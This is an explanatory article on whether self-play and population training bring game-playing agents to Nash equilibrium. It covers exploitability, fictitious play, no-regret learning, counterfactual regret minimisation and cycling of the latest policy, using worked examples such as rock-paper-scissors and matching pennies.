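# Whether self-play and population training produce Nash play in trained agents

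## What would it mean for a trained agent to play a Nash equilibrium?

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against itself. In population training, developers keep several programs and use them as one another's opponents, select among them, or both. In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, the usual account is that such training should end at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, credit self-play methods for computing equilibria with producing superhuman programs in Go, poker, Stratego and Diplomacy. Whether training reaches an equilibrium depends on the game, the learning algorithm and what one checks at the end, and people who say that a program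 "plays Nash" do not all check the same thing.

### Equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has two players with three pure strategies each. If a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, player 1's payoffs are these, with player 1 choosing the row:

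| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Player 2 gets the same numbers with the sign reversed. That makes the game zero-sum: one player's gain is always the other's loss.

A best response is a strategy that earns the most against the other players' given strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. No pair of pure strategies is stable, because at least one player can always gain by switching. A stable pair requires mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over the pure ones, with payoffs taken as averages. Suppose player 2 plays each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then each win, lose and tie equally often, so player 1 averages 0 with any of them or any mix of them. Player 1 therefore gains nothing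 by leaving the uniform mix, and the same is true for player 2 when player 1 plays it. The pair of uniform mixes is a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in this game.

John Nash gave the concept its general form in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), which proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may mix their strategies. *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) added a test: a set of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best response to what the others do.

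In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" earns as much against a uniform opponent as the uniform mix does, so payoffs alone give a learner no incentive to move towards the mix. The equilibrium probabilities are one third each because any other mix would let the opponent gain by changing strategy. An agent can therefore learn a best response to an equilibrium opponent and still be far from equilibrium.

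### Why equilibrium is a guarantee when interests are opposed

Player 1 can choose a strategy pessimistically, by assuming that player 2 will learn it and respond in the most damaging way, then picking the strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, that worst case is −1 for any pure strategy and 0 for the uniform mix. Player 2 can reason the same way and hold player 1 to 0.

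These two numbers, what player 1 can secure and what player 2 can hold player 1 down to, coincide in every finite two-player zero-sum game once mixing is possible. John von Neumann proved this in 1928, and the result is the minimax theorem:

$$\max_{x}\min_{y} u(x,y)=\min_{y}\max_{x} u(x,y)=v$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two players' mixed strategies, $u$ is player 1's expected payoff, and $v$ is the value of the game.

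*Zero Sum Games* (Rubinstein, 2005), a set of lecture notes, gives a short proof of the link to Nash equilibrium. In any equilibrium $(x^*, y^*)$, player 2 cannot gain by deviating. Since player 2's gains are player 1's losses, no deviation by player 2 can push player 1's payoff below $u(x^*,y^*)$, so $x^*$ secures at least that much against any strategy. Player 1 cannot gain by deviating either, so no strategy earns more against $y^*$, and therefore no strategy can secure more. Player 1's payoff is therefore $v$ in every equilibrium.

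Equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game are also interchangeable. Let $(x', y')$ be another equilibrium. The strategy $x'$ guarantees player 1 at least $v$, and $y^*$ holds player 1 to at most $v$, so the pair $(x', y^*)$ yields exactly $v$. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this pair is an equilibrium too. For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth option, "stone", with the same payoffs as rock. One team's program might mix rock, paper and scissors equally, while another team's, developed independently, might mix stone, paper and scissors equally. Even if the teams found different equilibria, their programs would be in equilibrium when they played each other. This is why it makes sense to call a single player's strategy a "Nash strategy" in a two-player zero-sum game, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) does. In other games, only a whole set of strategies, one per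 player, can be an equilibrium.

The guarantee is only that the player will average at least the value of the game over many games, and that value may be negative for the player in the worse seat. An equilibrium strategy also does not necessarily exploit mistakes. Against someone who always plays rock, the uniform mix averages 0, while paper would win every round.

### Two conventions, and no guarantee

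Both properties fail in general-sum games, where the players' interests are not simply opposed. An example from Nash's 1951 paper shows this with two strategies per player. Each player gets 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not, much like two drivers who meet on a narrow road and each keep left or right. The players' interests coincide completely, which makes this an extreme case of a general-sum game.

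The game has three equilibria. In two of them, both drivers keep left or both keep right, and each gets 1. In the third, both toss a coin, match half the time, and average −4.5. This is an equilibrium because keeping left and keeping right are equally bad against a partner who tosses a coin, so neither driver gains by switching. The equilibria therefore don't all have the same value, which Nash had already remarked can happen outside the zero-sum case.

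Interchangeability also fails, with worse consequences. "Keep left" and "keep right" each belong to an equilibrium, but a driver who keeps left and meets one who keeps right gets −10, the worst outcome in the game. Nash called games of this kind "unsolvable". Tossing a coin has the best worst case, an expected payoff of −4.5 whatever the partner does, but no sensible driver would want to do it. The zero-sum argument fails at its first step, which assumed that any deviation that hurt player 1 helped player 2, so that ruling out profitable deviations also ruled out harmful ones. In the driving game, a mismatch hurts both players. Neither driver has a reason to leave a shared convention, but that doesn't protect them from a partner who learned the other one, and agents that learn separately run into this problem.

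In a three-player zero-sum game, too, one player's deviation from a Nash equilibrium can harm a second player without benefiting the player who deviates, because the third player can gain what the second loses.

### Policies, training and exploitability

A strategy in game theory is called a policy in reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting rewards. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define a policy as a function from everything a player has seen and done to a probability distribution over the next action. Nash had analysed a small poker game in much the same way, with a probability for each action in each situation. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy is three probabilities. In large games, a neural network computes the probabilities.

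*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as any training in which an agent interacts with copies or past versions of itself. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the basic arrangement for chess. The input lists one side's pieces and then the other's, and swapping the two lists lets a single policy move for both sides. The opponent is then part of the learner's environment, so any standard method for training a single agent will run. But this environment changes with every update, because the policy being trained also plays the opponent.

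Population training replaces the single opponent with a pool of agents. A new agent may train against a weighted mixture of the pool's members and then join the pool. The pool also defines a smaller game, called the restricted game, in which each player chooses only which member of the pool will play for them.

To say how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, researchers use exploitability. In the notation of the minimax theorem above, with $x$ and $y$ now standing for the two players' policies, the definition that Rudolph and colleagues use is

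$$\mathrm{expl}(x,y)=\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\max_{x'}u(x',y)-\min_{y'}u(x,y')\Big)$$

where $u$ is again player 1's expected payoff. The first term is what player 1 could earn with a best response to $y$. The second is what $x$ would earn if player 2 switched to a best response. Subtract the current payoff $u(x,y)$ from both terms and the formula turns out to be the average of what the two players would gain by switching. It is zero exactly at equilibrium.

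If both players always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, player 1 could earn 1 by switching to paper. If player 2 switched instead, player 1 would get −1. Exploitability is therefore (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the highest possible in this game. If both play the uniform mix, neither can change the average payoff of 0 by switching, so exploitability is (0 − 0)/2 = 0. If both play rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, a player who switches to paper earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average, so exploitability is (0.25 − (−0.25))/2 = 0.25.

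Papers calculate this score differently, so comparing their numbers takes some care. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) averages the two gains, as above. *Easy as ABCs* (2024) adds them, so "always rock" would score 2. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* scores each player's strategy separately, by how far its worst-case payoff falls below the game's value.

The harder problem is that nobody can compute the formula's two best responses exactly in a large game. Researchers usually train an exploiter instead, an agent whose only task is to beat one fixed policy, as in *Approximate exploitability* (2020). A win shows that the policy has a weakness, but if the exploiter loses, a better one might still have won, so the attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability.

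In general-sum games, the sum of what each player could gain by deviating is still zero at every equilibrium, but this no longer guarantees that a player will do as well against other opponents. If two drivers both keep left, neither can gain by deviating, yet each would get −10 against a driver who keeps right.

### Four things the claim can mean

Suppose a crude self-play run on rock-paper-scissors starts with the policy "always rock". At every step, the algorithm replaces the policy with the best response to the previous version, so it cycles through paper, scissors and rock for 300 steps. Did this training produce Nash play?

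By one reading, the agent did play a Nash equilibrium. It held each of the three policies 100 times over the run, so its time-averaged strategy, which mixes the policies held at all steps, is the uniform mix, with exploitability 0. The classical convergence theorems for two-player zero-sum games concern this average. But training does not output the average as a strategy ready to use. Rudolph and colleagues explain that playing it means drawing one of the training steps at random at the start of each game, then following that step's policy until the game ends. This requires having saved those policies, or else training another network to imitate their mixture.

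A second reading uses the last iterate, the policy held when training stops. In the example this is "always scissors", with exploitability 1, the worst possible value, although the same run gets the best possible value on the first reading. Cai and colleagues stress that the last iterate is what the agents actually play, and that it may not converge even when the average does.

The claim can also be about a mixture over a pool of policies. For example, choosing uniformly at random among "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" before every game is an equilibrium strategy. However, the weights normally come from solving the game restricted to policies in the pool, and an equilibrium of that restricted game need not be an equilibrium of the full game. If the pool holds only "always rock" and "always paper", the restricted equilibrium is to always play paper, which has an exploitability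 of 1 in the full game because scissors beats it.

Finally, the claim can be about the one network that developers deploy. They may pick an earlier checkpoint over the last one, or have the program take its most probable action instead of drawing at random. The second choice can make a near-equilibrium strategy easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, a network that plays rock with probability 0.34 and the other two with probability 0.33 each has an exploitability of only 0.01. If it always takes its most probable action, it plays rock every time and loses every game to an opponent who plays paper.

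The video game StarCraft II provides an example of the last two readings within a single year. *AlphaStar* (2019), the AI laboratory DeepMind's January announcement of its StarCraft program, describes a league of competing agents and a "Nash distribution" over them, meaning the least exploitable mixture of the league's members. DeepMind drew the agents for its matches from this distribution "without replacement". This is not strictly a mixed strategy, because a mixed strategy's draws are independent. If the pool were rock, paper and scissors, an opponent who had seen the first two draws would know the third. In a league of hundreds, the difference is presumably smaller.

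By October, DeepMind (2019) had a version of AlphaStar with a single neural network for each of the game's three races. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues entered those networks on the game's public ranking system and used the Nash distribution only to analyse training progress. The networks ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. But they played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues state that these matches did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against opponents who could play it repeatedly to look for a weakness.

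## When does self-play provably reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games?

The simplest form of self-play trains each new policy to beat the previous one, as in the 300-step run above. Schmid (2021) proves in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that if the policies stop changing, they are in equilibrium, because each player's policy is then a best response to the other's. But the policies may not stop changing, and in rock-paper-scissors they never do.

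That the rock-paper-scissors cycle averages out to the equilibrium mix is a coincidence of this game. Schmid gives a smaller game in which even the average is bad. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | −2 |
| **B** | −2 | 4 |

In equilibrium both players choose A two thirds of the time, and the value is 0. Suppose they take turns best-responding, starting with player 1 on A. Player 2 answers with B, player 1 switches to B, player 2 switches to A, player 1 goes back to A, and the cycle repeats. Each player spends half the time on each action, so both average strategies are even mixes. Player 1 could earn 1 by always playing B against player 2's average, and player 2 could hold player 1 to −0.5 by always playing A against player 1's average. The average strategies therefore have an exploitability of 0.75, and longer training doesn't reduce it.

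Naive self-play can fail to converge even when a game has a pure equilibrium, so the failure can't be explained just by best responses being pure while the equilibrium is mixed. Schmid's counterexample is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action, water, which ties with everything. Both players choosing water is a pure equilibrium, but naive self-play can still cycle through the other three actions forever.

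### Games in which players see everything

Naive self-play does better in perfect-information games such as chess and Go, where players move in turn and see the whole position. Players never need to randomise to play optimally in these games, and in principle they can find optimal play by working backwards. The best choice at the last move doesn't depend on anything the opponent will do later, and it determines the best choice one move earlier, and so on back to the opening.

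Self-play can reproduce this reasoning only if each best response is subgame-perfect, meaning it chooses well in every position, including those the current opponent never enters. Suppose player 1 opens by going left. Player 2's best response needs a good reply to left, but its reply to right doesn't affect the result and can be a blunder. Player 1 then goes right to exploit the blunder. Player 2 fixes that reply, but player 1 no longer goes left, so the reply to left can become a blunder. This cycle can repeat indefinitely. Schmid states that subgame-perfect best responses guarantee that the sequence reaches optimal play.

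Even this depends on the game having a last move. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2020), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, cite Anne Condon's result that mutual best responses can also cycle in games of chance where only one player moves at a time but play can return to an earlier position.

Schmid notes that well-known successes such as the backgammon program TD-Gammon rely on the naive scheme. Developers have also applied it to Dota 2, a video game with hidden information, where it is not guaranteed to reach equilibrium.

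### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. In this algorithm, each player best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play, not just to the latest policy. In every round, both players treat the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as a mixed strategy and play the action that earns the most against it.

Matching pennies is a convenient example. Both players show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match, and player 2 wins 1 if they don't. The equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time. If players choose heads whenever both actions look equally good, the first eight rounds go like this:

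| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's heads so far | Player 2's heads so far | Exploitability of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 2 | heads | tails | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | heads | tails | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | tails | tails | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | tails | tails | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.40 |
| 6 | tails | tails | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0.33 |
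| 7 | tails | heads | 3 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0.29 |
| 8 | tails | heads | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.25 |

In round 4, for example, player 1 has seen tails twice and heads once, so switches to tails. Player 2 has seen only heads, so stays on tails to avoid a match. After 12 rounds, player 1 has shown heads 5 times and player 2 has shown heads 7 times, and exploitability has fallen to 0.17.

Julia Robinson proved, also in 1951, that these averages converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. The actions themselves need not settle. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes how players in rock-paper-scissors repeat one action once, the next three times, the next five times, and so on, so both players are predictable at any given moment.

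Researchers took much longer to work out how fast the averages converge. Robinson's argument implies that the distance to equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ after $t$ rounds, where $m$ and $n$ are the players' numbers of actions. If each player has ten actions, halving the distance could take $2^{18}$, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was $t^{-1/2}$, at which halving the distance would take four times as many rounds.

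Karlin's conjecture that fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$ is false. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, Daskalakis and Pan (2014) found games where it converges much more slowly, but only if ties are broken in the worst possible way at every step. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019) proved in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* that breaking ties in a fixed order restores Karlin's rate for those games. Wang then showed that the conjecture fails even without such tie-breaking, using a ten-action game that has no ties after the first move and where fictitious play converges only at $t^{-1/3}$. The game couples three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy cancels progress made in the others.

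In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* that no polynomial convergence rate holds in every game. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, they constructed a game with $(k+1)^2-5$ actions per player in which fictitious play converges at a rate of $t^{-1/k}$, again without ties after the first move. They verified the construction in the proof-checking language Lean. Halving the distance to equilibrium takes about 16 times as many rounds in their 20-action game and about 256 times as many in their 76-action game. Karlin's rate holds in some games, including rock-paper-scissors if both players start alike and break ties alike, but nobody has a general description of these games. The size of the steps partly explains the slow convergence, as *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports that an idealised version in continuous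 time converges at a rate of $1/t$.

### Two learners without regret

Another approach, no-regret learning, guarantees a speed of convergence that holds in every two-player zero-sum game. A player's regret is how much more they would have earned by playing their best single strategy throughout. A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero whatever the opponent does. Fictitious play is not a no-regret learner because it is deterministic. An opponent who predicts its moves can win every round of matching pennies, although at least one of "always heads" and "always tails" would have broken even or better.

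If both players use no-regret learners, their time-averaged strategies approach equilibrium. Cai and colleagues credit this result to Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights*. The proof is short. Let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the strategies in round $t$, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ their averages over $T$ rounds, and $\bar u$ player 1's average payoff. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's strategy, so a fixed strategy $x$ would have earned exactly $u(x,\bar y)$ per round against the sequence $y_1,\dots,y_T$. The two players' average regrets are therefore

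$$r_1=\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\bar u,\qquad r_2=\bar u-\min_y u(\bar x,y).$$

Adding them gives

$$r_1+r_2=\max_x u(x,\bar y)-\min_y u(\bar x,y)=2\,\mathrm{expl}(\bar x,\bar y).$$

The exploitability of the average strategies equals the mean of the two average regrets. The term $\bar u$ cancels because player 2 loses whatever player 1 earns, and this is where the proof needs a zero-sum game. The argument also proves the minimax theorem, because the payoff player 1 can guarantee and the payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to differ by at most $r_1+r_2$, which goes to zero.

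One no-regret learner is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. It starts each of $N$ actions with a weight of 1. In every round, it plays actions with probabilities proportional to their weights, then multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta r}$, where $r$ is what that action would have earned against the opponent's current strategy and $\eta$ is a step size.

Its regret bound comes from tracking the total weight, which starts at $N$. If the best single action would have earned $G$ in total, its weight ends at $e^{\eta G}$, and the total is at least that. In the other direction, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma (a standard inequality for bounded random quantities) implies that a round in which the learner earns $g$ multiplies the total by at most $e^{\eta g+\eta^2/8}$. If the learner earned $L$ altogether, then $e^{\eta G}\le N e^{\eta L+\eta^2T/8}$, and taking logarithms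 gives

$$G-L\le\frac{\ln N}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The best choice of step size is $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, which makes the right-hand side $\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$.

With three actions and 10,000 rounds, the step size is about 0.03 and total regret is at most about 74, or 0.0074 per round. If both players learn this way, the exploitability of their average strategies is also at most about 0.0074. On the −1 to 1 scale used for rock-paper-scissors above, this bound doubles to about 0.015, compared with an exploitability of 1 for "always rock". Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

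This bound covers the worst case, and self-play is easier because an opponent who is also learning in small steps changes only gradually. Schmid describes algorithms that exploit this by predicting the next round's payoffs, so that the average policies converge to equilibrium at a rate of $1/T$. These results concern the average policies, and with standard no-regret learners the current policies may keep cycling.

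### Hidden information

In poker, a player sees only their own cards and the bets. Situations that look the same to a player form an information set, and the player has to use the same strategy in all of them. Running multiplicative weights on a list of every pure strategy for the whole game is impractical because the list is too long. With only 30 information sets and two actions at each, a player already has $2^{30}$ pure strategies, more than a billion.

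Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, got around this with counterfactual regret minimisation, usually shortened to CFR. It puts a separate small learner at every information set. One iteration works as follows:

1. At each information set, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive accumulated regret. If three actions have regrets of 6, 2 and −3, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. If none is positive, the player chooses uniformly.
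2. The algorithm walks through the game tree and computes what each action at each information set would earn, if the player took it there and both players otherwise kept to their current strategies.
3. From this it subtracts what the current strategy earns at that information set. It multiplies the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would allow play to get there if the player tried to, and adds the result to the action's regret.
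4. It updates the average strategy, giving each iteration a weight equal to the probability that the player's own choices lead to that information set.

The weight in step 3 leaves out the player's own choices because a situation the player currently avoids would otherwise have a weight of zero, and the learner there could never detect that it had become worth entering. The average in step 4 must include those choices. Suppose a player reached some information set with probability 0.9 in one iteration and always called there, then reached it with probability 0.1 in the next and always folded. The average strategy should call 90% of the time, rather than the 50% that an unweighted average would give.

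Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. Driving each local regret to zero therefore drives the player's overall regret to zero, and the argument about averages then applies unchanged. Average regret falls as $1/\sqrt T$, multiplied by the number of information sets.

"Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information" tested counterfactual regret minimization on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker variant with fixed bet sizes and just under $10^{18}$ game states. Grouping similar hands together reduced the game to about $1.65\times10^{12}$ states and 57 million information sets. After two billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the average strategy's exploitability in this smaller game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with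 the 750 thousandths per hand that a player loses by always folding.

The general theorem does not guarantee such a good result. With that many information sets and iterations, its bound on average regret is over a thousand times the entire range of payoffs, so it rules out nothing. Zinkevich and colleagues mention a tighter bound specific to poker, but the convincing evidence is the exploitability they computed. They computed it only within the simplified game, though, and an opponent who distinguishes hands that the simplification lumps together might win much more.

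### Learning without knowing the rules

CFR walks through the game tree, so it needs the rules. Theorists also study learners that have to discover the rules by playing, usually in Markov games. A Markov game has a set of states, which both players can see. In each state, the players choose actions simultaneously, and their choices determine a payoff and the probability of moving to each next state. "Tabular" results assume that the learner keeps a separate entry for every state.

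Bai and Jin (2020), in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, gave what they believed was the first guarantee that self-play learns two-player zero-sum games from a reasonable amount of experience. Their algorithm keeps optimistic and pessimistic estimates of action values. Over $T$ steps, its total regret grows only as $\sqrt T$, even when measured against an opponent who could exploit the current policy at every step.

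The Nash V-learning algorithm in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) needs close to the fewest possible games. With $S$ states, $H$ steps, and $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, it needs on the order of $H^6S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$ games to get the players' combined gain from deviating below $\epsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Any algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^3S(A+B)/\epsilon^2$. Earlier methods scaled with $A\times B$ rather than $A+B$, which is 10,000 rather than 200 when each player has 100 actions. If a simulator can start from any state on request, exploration is no longer a problem, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an algorithm with provably optimal sample use.

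The guarantee for Nash V-learning applies to a policy that is played by drawing a past training game at random and using the policy from that game for the first step. At each later step, the player draws a random earlier visit to the current state and uses the policy from then. This requires storing every policy from training. In *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) gave an algorithm that outputs one ordinary policy and needs only a table with $S\times A\times B\times H$ entries. They mention Go as a game whose proportions suit their bound, and put its number of states at $2^{361}$. Nobody can store a table with around $10^{108}$ rows, let alone visit them all, so the guarantee has no practical use for Go.

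Bai and colleagues show why the simpler approach of giving each player a no-regret learner and averaging their play doesn't work efficiently in Markov games with unknown rules. An opponent's behaviour can depend on the past in complicated ways, and learning to do well against any such opponent is at least as hard as "learning parity with noise", a problem that cryptographers assume is intractable. CFR avoids this difficulty by treating every distinguishable history as a separate situation, but the computation it needs grows with the size of the whole game tree.

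Policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust a policy's parameters to raise its payoff, are much closer to what deep reinforcement learning does. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that two independent policy gradient learners can approach equilibrium in Markov games, but their proof requires one player to learn far more slowly than the other. For a target error of 0.1, the step sizes in their theorem differ by a factor of about 30,000, ignoring constants. The guarantee covers only the slower player, and only a policy drawn at random from the training run. It does not apply to ordinary self-play, where both sides learn at the same speed.

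### Assumptions that deep learning breaks

Every guarantee above requires feedback that is correct, at least on average. Sampling alone does not violate this requirement. Schmid describes versions of CFR that play one random game per iteration and divide its result by the probability of sampling it, which keeps the estimates correct on average. Sampling does make the estimates noisier, and the regret bound grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the least likely game. If a game consists of 20 two-way choices, sampled evenly, this increases the bound by a factor of about a million.

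A neural network's errors are worse than noise because they may not average out. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and a network's estimates of them are off by up to 0.05. In every round, the estimates may be 0.05 too high for the current strategy and 0.05 too low for the best alternative. Average regret can then stay at 0.1 however long training continues, instead of falling to the 0.0074 calculated above.

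The proofs also require the learner to cover every situation that could matter. CFR updates every information set or samples each with positive probability. Nash V-learning adds a bonus to the estimated value of states it has rarely visited. The policy gradient guarantee weakens as states become harder to reach. A deep agent trains mostly on positions that its own play reaches, and its network extrapolates to the rest. As with the unplayed reply to "right" above, a blunder in a position that never comes up does not reduce the agent's training reward, but an opponent can seek out that position.

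Finally, the algorithm has to store the average strategy. This is easy in a table, where CFR keeps one running total for each action at each information set. But if one neural network plays rock and another plays paper, averaging their weights does not generally produce a network that plays each half the time. In related work on policy gradients, Daskalakis and colleagues note that the proof that averaging works depends on convexity, which Markov games lack even when the policy is a table. That leaves the workarounds already mentioned, which are to save every old network or to train a new one to imitate their mixture. Imitation adds its own error.

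## Does the latest policy converge, or only the average over training?

The guarantees for no-regret learners apply to the average policy over training, but practitioners of deep reinforcement learning usually deploy the latest policy. A training run can therefore meet the theorems' conditions and still produce a policy that is easy to beat.

### Why gradient steps spiral outwards

Matching pennies is enough to show the problem. Let $x$ be player 1's probability of heads minus the probability of tails, and let $y$ be the same difference for player 2. Both lie between −1 and 1, player 1's expected payoff is $xy$, and the equilibrium is $x=y=0$. Exploitability is $(|x|+|y|)/2$.

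In gradient play, both players repeatedly adjust their own number in the direction that raises their own payoff. The slope of $xy$ with respect to $x$ is $y$, so player 1 adds $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Player 2 wants $xy$ to be low and subtracts $\eta x$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta x_t.$$

If one squares both equations and adds them, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

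$$x_{t+1}^2+y_{t+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(x_t^2+y_t^2).$$

Every step moves the policies farther from the equilibrium. With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% per step, so the distance grows about 1.64-fold in 100 steps. Over those steps, the policies circle the equilibrium about one and a half times. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not reverse it.

In the limit of infinitely small steps, the growth disappears and the path is a circle around the equilibrium, so the policies never get any closer to it. Kim and Bailey (2025), in *Characterizing Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games*, compare this limit to a mass on a frictionless spring, with $x$ and $y$ as its position and momentum. The time averages still converge. Since $x$ changes at rate $y$, the average of $y$ over a period $T$ is $(x(T)-x(0))/T$, which is at most $2/T$.

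Taking turns keeps the policies from escaping but doesn't make them converge. If player 2 responds to player 1's already updated $x$, the quantity $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ stays constant, so the policies stay on an ellipse. This is a special case of a conservation law that Kim and Bailey prove for alternating gradient play.

### Recurrence, drift and chaos

Multiplicative weights has the same problem. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of algorithms called follow-the-regularised-leader, which includes multiplicative weights and a form of gradient play. Each player keeps a running total of what every action would have earned, and plays the mixture that maximises this total minus a penalty for departing from a default mixture, usually the uniform one. The main theorem covers zero-sum games in continuous time with an interior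 equilibrium, meaning one in which every action is played with positive probability.

For multiplicative weights, the proof tracks the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the current strategy $x$ from the equilibrium strategy $x^*$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(x^*\|x)=\sum_i x^*_i\ln\frac{x^*_i}{x_i}.$$

It is zero when the two coincide and grows without limit as $x$ neglects an action that $x^*$ uses. In continuous time, each action's probability grows at a relative rate equal to its payoff minus the player's average payoff. Differentiating the two players' divergences gives

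$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(x^*\|x)=u(x,y)-u(x^*,y),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(y^*\|y)=u(x,y^*)-u(x,y).$$

The combined divergence from equilibrium changes at the rate $u(x,y^*)-u(x^*,y)$. If the equilibrium is interior, every action earns the same payoff against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, so both terms equal the value of the game. The rate is therefore zero, and the combined divergence stays constant.

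In matching pennies, this means that $(1-x^2)(1-y^2)$ is constant. If player 1 starts at 75% heads and player 2 at 50%, exploitability starts at 0.25 and oscillates between that and 0.37 forever. Paths can be more complicated in larger games, but Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that almost every run returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Regret still falls as $1/t$, so low regret is not evidence that the policies have settled.

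If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually stop playing the actions that no equilibrium uses and keep cycling among the rest. They settle only if the game has a single, pure equilibrium. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), by Perolat and colleagues, extends the recurrence result to games with hidden information.

Real algorithms take finite steps, which makes matters worse. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that with such steps the combined KL divergence from an interior equilibrium never falls, and play drifts towards the boundary, where some probabilities approach zero. Shrinking the steps over time or changing the penalty does not generally prevent this. The average policies can therefore approach equilibrium while the latest policies become more lopsided.

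Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, showed that multiplicative weights is also chaotic. A tiny difference in the players' accumulated payoffs doubles within a time on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps, or 10,000 steps at a learning rate of $\eta=0.01$. Even someone who knows the game and the algorithm may be unable to predict which policy a long run will end on.

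### Looking one step ahead

The gradient points along the circle, and a straight step along a circle ends outside it. The extragradient method corrects for this. Both players take a trial step, compute the gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. In the $xy$ game, this gives

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta(y_t-\eta x_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-\eta(x_t+\eta y_t).$$

The new terms, $-\eta^2x_t$ and $-\eta^2y_t$, pull towards the equilibrium. Each step multiplies the squared distance by $1-\eta^2+\eta^4$, which is 0.9901 for $\eta=0.1$. After 100 steps the distance is 0.61 times its starting value, compared with 1.64 times for plain gradient play.

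Extragradient computes two gradients per step. Optimistic updates compute only one and extrapolate from the last two. Player 1 adds $\eta(2y_t-y_{t-1})$ instead of $\eta y_t$, and player 2 does the equivalent. In the $xy$ game with $\eta=0.1$, this also leaves 0.61 of the initial distance to equilibrium after 100 steps. Optimistic multiplicative weights applies the same idea to probabilities, multiplying each action's weight by $e^{\eta(2r_t-r_{t-1})}$, where $r_t$ is the action's latest payoff. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization*, note that optimistic learners still have no regret against an arbitrary opponent, whereas extragradient learners can have large regret.

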